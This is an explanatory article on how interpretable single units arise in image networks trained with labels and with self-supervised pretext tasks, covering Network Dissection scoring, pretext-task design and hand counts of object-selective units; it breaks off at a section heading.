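# Unit interpretability under self-supervised and supervised image training

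## Units, detectors and the two kinds of training

Unit interpretability is the extent to which single components of a neural network match things that people have words for, such as cars, grass, stripes or the colour red. Researchers have studied it extensively in image-processing networks, where anyone can check a proposed match by looking at the pictures that the component responds to most strongly. The matches arise during training without anyone designing them. Evidence since 2017 suggests that their number and kind vary with the training task, in particular with whether people supplied the right answers.

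### Convolutional layers and units

An image network passes a picture through a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. In a convolutional layer the work falls to small grids of weights, known as kernels or filters. A filter slides across its input, and at each position the layer multiplies the weights by the input values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a map, with high values where the input resembles the filter's pattern and low values elsewhere. A unit is one such filter together with its map, and the numbers in the map are the unit's activations. (Papers also use "neuron", "channel" and "filter" for the same thing.)

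Most of the early comparisons use AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image classification contest for Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. It has eight layers, five of them convolutional. The last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units, each of which produces a 13 by 13 map of numbers for a photograph. A position in the first layer depends on a patch of the photograph only 11 pixels wide, while a position in conv5 depends on a patch big enough to hold a wheel, a head or a whole car. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) found that colour and texture detectors dominate AlexNet's two lowest layers and that more object and part detectors appear in conv5, so it compared networks at the last convolutional layer.

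### Where the right answers come from

A network starts with random weights. In each round of training, a program feeds it a batch of images, compares its outputs with the target outputs, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. One AlexNet that Bau and colleagues used as a baseline went through 300,000 rounds of 256 images each.

In supervised training, the targets are labels that people gave to the images. The usual example is ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object classes. The target for a photograph of a beagle is the class "beagle". Places205, the other relevant label set, has 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories such as kitchen and coast.

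Self-supervised training computes its targets from the data. In colouring, for example, a program removes the colour from a photograph and gives the network the grey version, and the target is the removed colour. No person has to label the photograph. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the first paper, describe such methods as exploiting structure that "comes for free from unlabeled images". The prediction problem is called a pretext task because researchers seldom want the coloured pictures themselves. They want the activations inside the network, which they can reuse for other work such as classification.

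Neither kind of training specifies what a single unit should respond to. The error is measured on the network's final output, and the weights of conv5 change only to reduce it. Yet the project page for *Network Dissection*, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, shows units that respond to airplanes, trains and dogs in networks trained with labels that named only places. Such units might help because scenes consist of objects, and an airplane is good evidence of an airport. But they are a by-product of training, so researchers have to search for them.

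### The Network Dissection score

Network Dissection, the method that gave the 2017 paper its title, automates the search. It treats each unit as a crude program for outlining one concept in images and measures how good the outlines are. The network needs no further training and has to process the test images only once.

The test images come from Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset", which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. Broden has 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes (such as street), objects (flower), parts (headboard), materials (metal), textures (swirly) and colours (pink). For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears, but scene and texture labels cover whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

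The procedure first sets a separate threshold for each unit, so that a unit with generally large activations has no advantage over one with small ones. A conv5 unit produces about 10.7 million activations over Broden's 63,305 images, and its threshold is the value that only the top 0.5% of these activations, about 53,000, exceed. That averages less than one map position per image, but the strong activations cluster in the images that contain whatever the unit responds to.

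Next, the method enlarges the unit's coarse map to the size of the annotation, filling in the values between the original positions by interpolation, and keeps the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask. If M is the mask of unit k on an image and L is the region that the annotation marks as concept c, the score is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

where the bars stand for a number of pixels. IoU is short for intersection over union: the area that the two regions share, divided by the area that they cover together. The sums run over the dataset, leaving out images with no label from c's category, so that a texture unit loses nothing on photographs where nobody annotated textures. A unit is a detector if its best IoU with any Broden concept exceeds 0.04.

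An invented example, with totals far smaller than the real ones, shows how demanding this is. Suppose a unit's mask covers 10,000 pixels over the dataset, cars cover 30,000, and 2,000 pixels belong to both. Adding the two areas counts the shared pixels twice, so the union is 10,000 + 30,000 − 2,000 = 38,000 pixels. The IoU is 2,000/38,000 = 0.053, so the unit passes. With 1,500 shared pixels, the IoU would be 1,500/38,500 = 0.039 and the unit would fail.

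The cut-off is low, since this unit passes with four fifths of its mask on something other than cars and only one car pixel in fifteen covered. But the threshold limits the size of the mask, which keeps scores down for large concepts. Even if all 10,000 pixels of the mask lay on cars, the score would be only 0.33, and no unit can pass for a concept with more than 25 times the area of its mask. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off alters the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ordering of the networks stable, so its exact value matters less for comparisons between networks.

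### Counting detectors

One unit may pass for several concepts, "car" and "wheel" for instance. Only the highest-scoring label counts. Here are five invented units:

| Unit | Best-matching concept | IoU | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car | 0.12 | car |
| 2 | car | 0.05 | car |
| 3 | striped | 0.07 | striped |
| 4 | sky | 0.06 | sky |
| 5 | tree | 0.02 | nothing |

Four of the five units are detectors. There are three unique detectors, counted as the number of different concepts with at least one detector, because the two car units share a concept. Every unit has a best-matching concept, but the fifth unit's match is too poor for it to count as a detector.

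The group behind the method has published such lists for real networks. MIT CSAIL's list for conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205, *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, contains 51 detectors with object labels and 36 with texture labels. The remaining 12 have labels for scenes, parts, materials and one colour, red. A car unit has the highest score, 0.19. Six units share the label "tree". "Skyscraper" counts as two of the 61 concepts because Broden has it as both an object and a scene. The other 157 units score below the cut-off, many of them with best scores of 0.02 or 0.03.

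The two counts do not always rise together. A list for the same network early in its training, MIT CSAIL's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, has almost as many detectors but fewer than half the concepts, and ten of the units are labeled "grass". Zhou and colleagues prefer to measure a network's interpretability by its number of unique detectors because this reflects the diversity of the concepts. That is a reasonable choice, though it leaves out how many units detect each concept.

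Bau and colleagues also compared the automatic labels with people's judgement, using another AlexNet trained on Places205. Crowd workers saw fifteen images for each unit, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and voted on whether a given phrase described most of the patches. For the 194 of 256 conv5 units that people had been able to describe validly, the raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of the descriptions written by other people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. The labels are therefore usable at conv5 but poor in the first layer, where Broden has few suitable words.

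Some of the disagreements cross categories. Human annotators described one unit in the fourth convolutional layer as a window detector, while the method labelled it "chequered", which is a texture. An error like this doesn't affect a count of how many units match some concept, but it can distort a comparison of object detectors with texture detectors.

The vocabulary also limits the method, because a unit that responds cleanly to something absent from Broden scores badly, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. Their group's later paper *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* (2020) replaces Broden's annotations with the output of a second network trained to label the pixels of an image, but the list of concepts is still finite.

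### One unit or many

A network can hold information about cars without having a unit that detects cars. The 256 activations at one position of conv5 can be treated as a point in a space with 256 axes, one for each unit. A feature is axis-aligned if it lies along one of these axes, so that it can be read from a single unit. In a distributed code, the feature lies at an angle to the axes, and reading it requires combining many units, for example by a weighted sum.

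If one unit responds to cars and dogs, another to cars and the sea, and a third to cars and lamps, none of them is a car unit in the ordinary sense. But the sum of their activations makes cars stand out, because only a car activates all three. The next layer can compute this sum, since its units compute weighted sums, so the network may still classify cars perfectly well. Its Network Dissection scores drop, however, because part of each unit's mask falls on dogs, water or lamps. If the network spreads "car" over enough units, and mixes enough other things into each of them, no unit will reach 0.04 for cars.

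Bau and colleagues did not expect a real network to be at either extreme, and earlier work had already found concepts that line up with a combination of several units. Bau and colleagues also state that their score does not measure discriminative power, which is how well a layer's activations distinguish classes of images. A random rotation of the axes destroys most of a layer's detectors without losing any information, so the score can fall sharply while discriminative power stays the same.

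If one network has 60 unique detectors and another has 20, the second network's activations may contain less visual information. The second network may also hold the same information in a distributed code, or have units that match concepts missing from Broden. The count alone cannot distinguish these cases, and each would need a different explanation of how training produced it.

Bau and colleagues found in 2017 that networks trained on labels had more unique detectors, many of them for objects, than self-supervised networks, which had mostly texture detectors. Because the score covers only single units and listed concepts, such a comparison can show only whether the training signal changes how many units match concepts and which concepts they match.

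## How pretext tasks trained image networks without labels, 2015 to 2017

The self-supervised networks dissected in 2017 date from a few years when computer vision groups were trying many different pretext tasks. ImageNet had shown how much a network gains from a million labelled photographs, but labels are expensive and the web holds billions of photographs without them. Zhou and colleagues dissected twelve of the resulting networks. One had learned to predict the sound that accompanied a video frame, and the other eleven learned from the tasks below. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR (2020) and masked autoencoders (2022), which learn to fill in hidden parts of a picture, have since replaced these tasks.

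### Context prediction

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, took their idea from language models that learn about a word by predicting its neighbours. Their program cuts a patch 96 pixels square from a photograph and a second patch from one of the eight neighbouring positions, chosen at random. The network receives only the two patches and has to predict which of the eight positions around the first patch the second came from. The photographs were the 1.3 million ImageNet training images, without their labels.

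If one patch shows a dog's nose and the other an ear, anyone who knows what a dog looks like can say that the ear belongs above the nose and to one side. Doersch and colleagues expected a network to need this sort of knowledge of objects and their parts. Each patch goes through its own AlexNet-like stack of layers, and the two stacks share weights. Only two layers near the end receive input from both patches, so the network has to do most of the recognition on each patch separately.

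The task was hard. The network chose the right position for 38.4% of pairs from a new set of photographs, where guessing would give 12.5%, and people did about as well as the network. Doersch and colleagues suspected that patches on objects would be easier, but accuracy rose only to 39.2% when both patches came from inside an object's bounding box, though it reached 45.6% for cars. The network had evidently learned about the layout of backgrounds too, and the task rewards that knowledge, such as that sky is above grass, as much as knowledge of objects.

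Even without labels, ImageNet's photographs reflect some human selection, because people collected them to show particular objects. To test whether this mattered, Doersch and colleagues trained on two million photographs from an automatically collected set. The resulting features were slightly less useful for detecting objects than those learned from ImageNet, but still much better than no pre-training.

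### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a low-level cue that lets a network solve a pretext task without knowledge of objects. In context prediction, a line or texture that continues from one patch into the next can reveal their relative position. Doersch and colleagues therefore left a 48-pixel gap, half a patch's width, between patches and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels.

In early tests, the network still treated some patches as similar because they came from the same place in their photographs, regardless of what they showed. The cause was chromatic aberration, a lens defect that focuses different colours slightly differently. In some cameras, one colour channel, usually green, is shrunk slightly towards the centre of the image relative to the others. The mismatch grows towards the borders, so a patch's colour fringes indicate where on the lens it came from. A network that can locate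 both patches from their fringes can predict their relative position without recognising anything in them.

To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict a patch's absolute position. On the 10% of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting the best 10% overstates the network's accuracy, but the error on the best 10% rose to 0.321 when the team removed most of the difference between green and magenta. This is good evidence that the network had been using the colour fringes.

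That colour adjustment was one of two remedies. The other kept one of a patch's three colour channels, chosen at random, and filled the other two with noise. The two remedies worked about equally well in later tests of the features. Both block the shortcut but also remove colour information that could have helped the network to recognise things.

### Jigsaw puzzles

The relative position of two patches is often ambiguous because a piece of plain sky, for example, could go in any of several places above a roof. In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, Noroozi and Favaro (2016) gave the network nine tiles at once, so that placing one rules out positions for the others. Their program crops a square from an ImageNet photograph, divides it into a three-by-three grid, cuts a tile 64 pixels wide from each cell, and shuffles the tiles. Nine tiles have 362,880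 possible orders, but the program chooses from a fixed list of at most 1,000, and the network learns to predict the chosen order's number on the list.

As in context prediction, each tile passes separately through a copy of the same layers, and later layers combine the results. Stacking all nine tiles together at the input tends to let the network take a shortcut by matching textures across tiles. Training on the same 1.3 million photographs took two and a half days, compared with four weeks for context prediction. It used an average of 69 puzzles per photograph, because with only one the network could learn to tie a tile's appearance to a fixed position without comparing it with the other tiles.

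Noroozi and Favaro also left random gaps between the tiles, equalised each tile's average brightness and contrast, and shifted the colour channels against one another by up to two pixels to hide chromatic aberration. They then removed these countermeasures one at a time. The last column below gives the score of an object detector that used the trained network as its starting point; higher is better.

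| Countermeasure removed | Puzzles solved | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 52.6 |
| Gaps between tiles | 98% | 47.7 |
| Equal brightness and contrast | 90% | 43.5 |
| Shifted colour channels | 89% | 51.1 |

Every shortcut made the network better at puzzles and worse at detecting objects. The brightness shortcut reduced detection performance the most, although it raised puzzle accuracy by only two points. So accuracy on a pretext task is a poor guide to what the network has learned, and a harmful shortcut may barely change it.

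The choice of shuffles also affected detection scores. With ten very different orders, the network solved 97% of puzzles but scored 49.2 on detection. With 1,000 orders that differed from one another in about four tiles on average, it solved 54% and scored 50.2. The best detection score, 53.2, came from 1,000 orders that differed in about eight tiles. Noroozi and Favaro concluded that "a good self-supervised task is neither simple nor ambiguous".

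Noroozi and Favaro also tested how far solving puzzles and classifying objects depend on the same features. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet labels, froze its first four layers, and retrained the rest on puzzles. It solved 83%, close to the 88% of a network trained only on puzzles, so features learned from labels are useful for puzzles. They then froze all five convolutional layers of the puzzle network and trained new upper layers to classify ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 34.6%, rising to 45.3% when they retrained conv5 as well. They took this as a sign that conv5, the layer later dissected, had begun to specialise in puzzles.

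### Colouring and cross-channel prediction

Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) trained the colouring network in *Colorful Image Colorization* on the same 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The network takes a photograph's lightness channel, which is the grey picture, and predicts the two channels that together specify the colour at each position.

An apple may be red, green or yellow, so a network that colours greyscale photographs by minimising its average error will predict a dull mixture. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided the range of colours into 313 bins and trained the network to predict a probability for each bin. They also gave extra weight to errors on rare colours, because clouds, walls and pavements fill most photographs with near-greys. When human viewers saw a real photograph next to its recoloured version, they mistook the recoloured one for the real one in 32% of trials, compared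 with the 50% expected from perfect colouring.

Predicting some colours requires recognising the object, such as a ladybird, which is red, or a school bus, which is often yellow. For the grass, sky and foliage that fill much of a photograph, surface texture may be enough. Zhang and colleagues name both cues. They also checked whether the network was simply using lightness, since a pixel's lightness alone is some guide to its likely colour. Given a grey version of a standard colour chart, the network could not recover the colours, but it gave different colours to two vegetables of nearly equal lightness. Blurring the picture changed the vegetables' colours considerably, possibly because it removed the pattern on the courgette's skin. These are single examples, but they suggest that the network used texture to identify things.

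A colouring network never receives colour as input. *Split-Brain Autoencoders* (Zhang, Isola and Efros, 2016) addressed this by dividing a network lengthwise into two halves that do not communicate. One half predicts colour from lightness, and the other predicts lightness from colour. After training, the halves together form one network that takes in the whole photograph. The dissection papers call this task cross-channel prediction. In an AlexNet, the split gives 128 of the 256 conv5 units access only to lightness and the other 128 access only to colour.

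The split prevents the network from copying its input. Zhang and colleagues also trained an undivided network to reproduce the full colour photograph it was given. They then froze the layers and trained a simple classifier to sort the conv5 activations into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The copying network reached 11.5% accuracy, below the 14.1% of a network with random weights. The divided network, trained with the same kind of error measure, reached 32.3%. It is less clear what the half that predicts lightness has to recognise. On its own, that task produced weaker features than colouring did, with about 19% to 22% accuracy on the same test.

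### Inpainting and tasks from video

Inpainting, in which a network fills in a missing region of an image, also used photographs. Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) argued in *Context Encoders* that it gives a much richer training signal than context prediction, because the network predicts about 15,000 values per example instead of making one choice out of eight. Chromatic aberration also doesn't help the network solve this task. But when the hole was always a central square, the network learned features tied to the square's border, so the team switched to holes of random shape and position.

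The remaining tasks use video or a moving camera. *Learning to See by Moving* (Agrawal, Carreira and Malik, 2015) and *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion* (Jayaraman and Grauman, 2015) rely on egomotion, the camera's own movement. A camera fixed to a car moves with the car, so the car's sensors supply the targets at very little cost (*Self-supervised Visual Feature Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, 2019). *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations using Videos* (Wang and Gupta, 2015) tracks moving patches through YouTube videos. *Object-Centric Representation Learning from Unlabeled Videos* (Gao, Jayaraman and Grauman, 2016) uses a similar network but starts from regions that look likely to contain objects.

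*Shuffle and Learn* (2016) trains a network to tell whether video frames are in the right order. It uses three frames because two can be ambiguous. For example, two frames of someone holding a coffee cup may show them picking it up or putting it down. *Transitive Invariance for Self-supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2017) introduced the task that Zhou and colleagues call transinv, which combines several kinds of match between patches. If one patch matches a second and the second matches a third, the first and third can also count as a match. Its network is based on VGG, a deeper design than AlexNet, while the other eleven networks are AlexNets or close variants.

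| Task | Input | Target | Training data | What helps to solve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting (Pathak and colleagues) | Photograph with up to a quarter removed | Missing pixels | ImageNet photographs | Surrounding textures and shapes; what usually belongs in such a place |
| Egomotion (Jayaraman and Grauman) | Frames with a record of the camera's motion | Features that change predictably with the motion | KITTI driving videos | How a view changes when the camera turns or advances |
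| Learning by moving (Agrawal and colleagues) | Two frames taken close together | Camera motion between them | Frames from a moving vehicle | Finding the same points in both frames |
| Tracking (Wang and Gupta) | First and last patch of a 30-frame track; random patch from another video | Tracked patches closer in feature space than the random one | Up to 8 million patches from 100,000 videos | What stays the same as a thing moves |
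| Video frame order (*Shuffle and Learn*) | Three frames | Whether the order is right | Videos of human actions | Poses and the course of a movement |
| Object-centric alignment (Gao and colleagues) | Pairs of object-like regions | Paired regions close in feature space | Millions of pairs from unlabelled videos | What two views of an object share |
| Transinv (*Transitive Invariance for Self-supervised Visual Representation Learning*) | Patches linked directly or through other patches | Linked patches close in feature space | Unlabelled videos | What different views and similar objects share |

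Noroozi and Favaro argued that tracking and puzzles teach a network different things. Two views of one moving car share its colour and texture, so a network can match them on those alone. The tiles of a puzzle often share colour and texture too, but the network can't use that to work out which tile goes where, so it has to rely on how the parts differ. Noroozi and Favaro were making the case for their own method, the puzzles, but their argument can be tested on units. If they are right, tracking should produce texture units, and puzzles should produce more units for parts.

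### Transfer to PASCAL VOC

To test whether a network's features were useful for other tasks, these researchers usually chose PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. They copied the pretrained weights into a new network and trained it further on the VOC labels, a step called fine-tuning. They then measured how well the network named the objects in a photograph (classification), drew boxes around them (detection) or outlined them pixel by pixel (segmentation).

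Jitendra Malik bet Alexei Efros one gelato, which Malik would buy if, by 23 September 2015, a method without extra human annotations matched R-CNN, a leading detector pre-trained on ImageNet labels. Hays quotes the bet in the lecture slides *“Unsupervised” Self Supervised Deep Learning* and calls it "just a bit premature". Efros co-wrote the context prediction paper, whose network scored 46.3 on VOC detection in 2015, compared with 54.2 for R-CNN.

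Zhang and colleagues collected most of the scores below in their split-brain paper. The VOC scores for puzzles come from Noroozi and Favaro's own paper. All scores are out of 100, and a dash means neither paper gives a score.

| Pre-training | VOC classification | VOC detection | VOC segmentation | ImageNet accuracy from frozen conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 79.9 | 56.8 | 48.0 | 50.5 |
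| Jigsaw puzzles | 67.6 | 53.2 | 37.6 | 28.3 |
| Cross-channel prediction | 67.1 | 46.7 | 36.0 | 32.8 |
| Colouring | 65.9 | 46.9 | 35.6 | 31.8 |
| Context prediction | 65.3 | 51.1 | – | 29.6 |
| Tracking | 63.1 | 47.2 | – | – |
| Inpainting | 56.5 | 44.5 | 29.7 | 15.5 |
| Learning by moving | 54.2 | 43.9 | – | – |
| Video frame order | – | 42.4 | – | – |
| Egomotion | – | 41.7 | – | – |
| None (random weights) | 53.3 | 43.4 | 19.8 | 14.1 |

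Some details of the tests differ between rows, so small gaps mean little, but the large ones are clear. Training with labels gave the best result in every column. For detection, networks trained on camera motion or frame order did only slightly better or slightly worse than networks with random weights. The self-supervised networks therefore varied widely in quality.

The last column, which gives the ImageNet results, is the most informative about units. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a VOC score describes a network whose units differ somewhat from those the pretext task produced. The ImageNet test does not change the units. It fits a simple classifier to all of conv5 at once, so it can also detect class information that is spread across many units. By this measure, conv5 of the self-supervised networks held much less readily usable information about object classes than conv5 of the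 label-trained network.

Conv5 was often not the best layer in the networks trained without labels. Accuracy in the label-trained network rose at every layer up to conv5, but the puzzle network peaked at 34.7% in conv3 and the context network at 31.7% in conv4. This comparison favours the label-trained network, which had been trained on the same classes used in the test. When Zhang and colleagues tested on scene categories from Places instead, its accuracy also fell slightly, from 39.4% in conv4 to 38.7% in conv5. The puzzle network's accuracy fell more, from 35.5% in conv3 to 31.3% in conv5.

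### Units in the original papers

Researchers already knew that object units could arise without labels. Wang and Gupta cite earlier work by Quoc Le and colleagues, who trained a very large network to reproduce unlabelled images and found units that responded strongly to human heads and cat faces. Doersch and colleagues were less impressed because it had taken a million hours of processor time to discover three objects.

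Most of the evidence in the pretext-task papers concerns whole layers. Doersch and colleagues looked for patches with similar activations across a layer and found that patches showing car wheels matched each other. Similar textures matched as readily as objects did, so they added a check on spatial arrangement, which let them sort unlabelled photographs into clusters of cats, birds and human torsos. These results do not show that any single unit represented a wheel or a cat, and *Colorful Image Colorization* shows no units.

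Wang and Gupta include a figure of single units, with the image regions that activated each one most. Noroozi and Favaro give the fullest account. They ran a million patches from ImageNet photographs through the puzzle network, ranked the patches by how strongly they activated each unit, and printed the top 16 for six units per layer. The units in the first two layers responded to textures, and one in conv3 responded to faces. Conv4 had units for the top of a dog's head, the centre of the head, the neck, the front legs and the back legs, while conv5 had units for other parts of objects and for parts of scenes. Some units responded to grass, water or fur.

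These pictures show that a network trained without labels can have units for faces and dog parts. They don't show how common such units are, because Noroozi and Favaro picked the six "most significant" units in each layer by hand, from as many as 384, and deliberately chose the dog parts. The pictures also come from a version of the network trained without the countermeasures against chromatic aberration.

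## Counts of object-selective units, made by hand in 2016

To find out how common object-selective units are, someone has to look at every unit in a layer. Owens, Wu and colleagues did this for four networks, three of them trained without labels, in *Ambient Sound Provides Supervision for Visual Learning* (2016). They were mainly interested in their own pretext task, predicting sound from a video frame. They repeated the counts and added some experiments in an extended version, *Learning Sight from Sound* (2017).

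### The earlier count on scene labels

The method came from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each unit, a worker looked at the 60 images that activated it most strongly, named what they had in common, and marked those that didn't fit. Workers could choose any name, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines". To catch careless work, the team included three images in each set that activated the unit very weakly, and workers had to reject these before they could submit. When the team sorted units by type of concept, it kept only those for which more than 75% of the images fitted the name.

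Zhou, Khosla and colleagues compared two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet's objects and one on Places205's scenes. The Places network had more object-selective units, although its labels named no objects. The kinds of object also differed, with 15 units for dogs in the ImageNet network and 15 for buildings in the Places network.

To explain why the Places network had units for some objects and not others, the team used scene photographs in which people had outlined every object. The number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object occurred in the photographs, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most useful clue. The units therefore seemed to match the objects useful for the task more closely than the objects common in the photographs. If that holds for other tasks, a network that predicts sound should have units for things that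 make sounds.

### Predicting sound from one frame

Almost every video already has a soundtrack, which often indicates what is in the picture. But the sound doesn't always match the image. A dog in view may not bark, and the person speaking may be behind the camera.

Owens and colleagues summarised 3.75 seconds of the soundtrack as a sound texture, a set of statistics averaged over that time, rather than train their network to produce the sound itself. A picture of a crowd suggests speech but gives little idea of the words or their timing. To compute the texture, a bank of 32 filters splits the sound into frequency bands, roughly as the inner ear does, and the program tracks how the strength of each band rises and falls. Each band contributes its average strength, its standard deviation, and how much it fluctuates at each of ten speeds between 0.5 and 200 times a second, which makes 384 numbers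 across all the bands. Another 117 record how closely pairs of nearby bands rise and fall together, and the last one is the overall loudness, for a total of 502. Wind and breaking waves resemble white noise, so their bands are less correlated than those of speech.

The team then sorted the textures into 30 clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that places 30 centres so that each texture lies close to one of them. The number of the nearest centre became the frame's target. The team dropped training examples that were further from their centre than the median distance, which removed about half. They trained the network, a close variant of AlexNet, to predict the cluster from a single frame. The training set was 1.8 million frames from 360,000 Flickr videos, most of them personal recordings.

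The algorithm was given no labels for the sounds, but many clusters matched a kind of scene. One contained fairly quiet indoor scenes with children, another crowds talking, and another water, usually with loud wind. The network predicted the correct cluster for 15.8% of test frames, compared with 6.6% for always choosing the most common one, so it had learned something about sound from images, though most of its predictions were still wrong.

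### The hand count

Owens and colleagues ran 200,000 frames from their Flickr test videos through each network and collected the 60 that most strongly activated each conv5 unit. They blacked out everything except the regions where the unit's activation reached at least half its maximum. Three raters per unit judged whether many of the visible regions showed the same kind of object and, if so, named it and marked the images that contained it. A unit counted as object-selective if at least 60% of its images showed the object. One of the researchers then gave the unit a name from the list of objects in SUN, a database of annotated scenes.

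Unlike the 2014 study, this one did not accept textures as labels, so a unit for stripes would not count. It did accept surfaces with ordinary names, such as grass, sky and water. The count therefore includes many units that a stricter reader would call texture units.

Out of 256 units, 117 were object-selective in the Places network, 91 in the sound network, 72 in Wang and Gupta's tracking network, and 27 in the network that Agrawal and colleagues trained to predict camera motion. Owens and colleagues call this last network the egomotion model, but it is the "learning by moving" network, not Jayaraman and Grauman's. The network trained with labels had the highest count, as Owens and colleagues had expected, but the sound network reached more than three quarters of that count without labels.

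Many of the tracking network's 72 units responded to grass, ground or water. This fits Noroozi and Favaro's argument that a network can match two views of a moving thing by colour and texture alone. The sound network also had some units of this kind, such as those for sky and fields, but it had more for things with a definite shape, such as people and babies. Bau and colleagues later found detectors for people and cars in the same network with their automatic method, which scores outlines over a whole dataset, so its totals may differ from the hand counts.

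Owens and colleagues also examined the context-prediction network of Doersch and colleagues, but they give no total for it. Many of its units responded to a position in the image rather than to an object. One responded most strongly to the upper-left corner. Such a unit would help the network work out where a patch came from, and it could detect the colour fringes that Doersch and colleagues had discovered. This network, the tracking network and the camera-motion network had all trained on small crops, but Owens and colleagues tested them on nearly whole images, which may have reduced the number of object units found.

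### Objects that make sounds

Owens and colleagues next checked whether the sound network's units were selective for objects with characteristic sounds. One of them judged whether each object category had a characteristic sound in the videos where it appeared. Fireworks did not qualify, because the soundtrack in those videos was usually wind or people talking.

The sound network had 49 units for objects with characteristic sounds, and the Places network had 26. For all other objects, the sound network had 42 and the Places network had 91. The sound network had fewer units in total only because it had fewer for objects without characteristic sounds, which were less useful for its task.

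The team also listened to the top 30 video clips for each unit. For units that detected a sound-making object, the object's sound was audible in 81.2% of clips for the sound network and 75.9% for the Places network. The paper's overall figures, 43.7% and 16.9%, are these rates multiplied by each network's share of such units (49/91 and 26/117), so the larger gap between them mostly reflects the unit counts.

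Many of the 49 units were selective for people, including adults, babies and crowds. Home videos are full of people, while the Places network had trained on photographs chosen to show scenes, so the difference between 49 and 26 could come from the training images as well as from the task.

### The effect of the test images

The counts also depend on the pictures the raters see. When Owens and colleagues replaced the Flickr frames with 200,000 images drawn equally from SUN and ImageNet, the sound network's total fell from 91 to 67, although the network had not changed. Units for babies, in particular, made up a smaller share.

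A unit counts as a baby detector only if at least 36 of its 60 strongest images show babies. If the collection has too few babies, the unit fails however strongly it responds to them. SUN consists of scenes and has more labelled trees, lamps and windows than people, so it is poorly suited to testing the sound network. The Flickr frames were well suited because they came from the same source as the network's training data.

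The tracking network had 61 object-selective units on the new images, down from 72. It now had only 6 fewer than the sound network, compared with 19 fewer before, and a gap of 6 is too small to say much about which network has more. Grass, plants and similar surfaces still dominated the tracking network's list, so the two networks still differed in the kinds of objects they detected. Owens and colleagues give new totals for these two networks only, so the gap between sound and Places labels may also look different on other images. In the 2014 study, 115 units in the Places network did not detect objects, which leaves 141 that did, compared with 117 here. A count of object-selective units depends on the images and the selection rule as well as the network, so a difference of about twenty between two studies may not be meaningful.

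### Why sound might produce object units

Owens and colleagues suggest that the differences come from what each task requires. Tracking, camera motion and context prediction all involve comparing images or patches in fine detail, which may push conv5 towards colour and geometric changes rather than object identity. Sound depends little on lighting, camera angle or scene layout. Two waterfalls may look different but sound alike, so to put them in the same cluster the network has to detect something they share, such as the water.

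They tested part of this by keeping the videos and changing the target from sound textures to visual textons, which are small local patterns. They counted how often each of 512 textons occurred in each frame, clustered the counts as before, and trained a network to predict the cluster. Its units were rarely object-selective and generally responded to things like grass and water. Owens and colleagues think the network learned to approximate the textons, which it could do without recognising anything.

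This control is more informative than the comparison with Places, because both networks learned from the same source of videos without labels. Training on a target computed from the soundtrack produced many object units, while training on one computed from the picture produced few, which is good evidence that the prediction target affects which units form. The soundtrack result also counts against the idea that object units need human labels.

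The choice of training videos also matters. For the 2017 paper, the team retrained the sound network, still without labels, on videos from AudioSet, a collection that people had sorted into 527 categories of sound, many of them musical. The raters again saw Flickr frames. Like the old network, the new one had many units for human faces, but it also had many for musical instruments. The task was the same, so the new units must come from the videos. People had chosen those videos to cover particular sounds, so some human selection influenced the training even though the network didn't use the labels.

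### Information that the count misses

Owens and colleagues qualify their explanation by noting that the networks with few object-selective units may hold information about objects in a more distributed form, which examining one unit at a time would not reveal.

Their own classification tests give this some support. They froze each network and trained a simple classifier to name the objects in PASCAL VOC photographs, using the activations of the last convolutional layer. In one version, the classifier received only each unit's highest activation anywhere in the image, which matters most in choosing a unit's top 60 images. In the other, it received activations from a grid of positions. Scores are out of 100, and the units are those from the Flickr count.

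| Training | Object-selective units | Score from highest activations | Score with positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places labels | 117 | 59.0 | 63.2 |
| Sound | 91 | 36.7 | 45.8 |
| Tracking | 72 | 33.5 | 42.2 |
| Camera motion | 27 | 22.7 | 31.1 |
| Context prediction | no total given | 27.7 | 46.7 |

Among the four networks with a count, those with more object-selective units scored higher in both versions, though not proportionally. The sound network had 78% as many object-selective units as the Places network but scored much lower, so its units were either less reliable or selective for objects that VOC doesn't test.

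Context prediction is an exception to the pattern. Its score was far below the sound network's when the classifier received only the highest activations, but slightly above it when the classifier also received their positions. Its slightly finer grid (seven by seven instead of six by six) may have helped. The layer evidently held about as much usable information about objects as the sound network's did, but much of it was in where the units responded. Raters looking at the images that activated a unit most strongly would have missed most of that information. The test shows that a network with few recognisable object units can support object recognition about as well as one with 91. It does not establish a distributed code in the strict sense, because it separates positions from highest activations and lets the classifier combine units in both versions.

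## The 2017 comparison by Network Dissection

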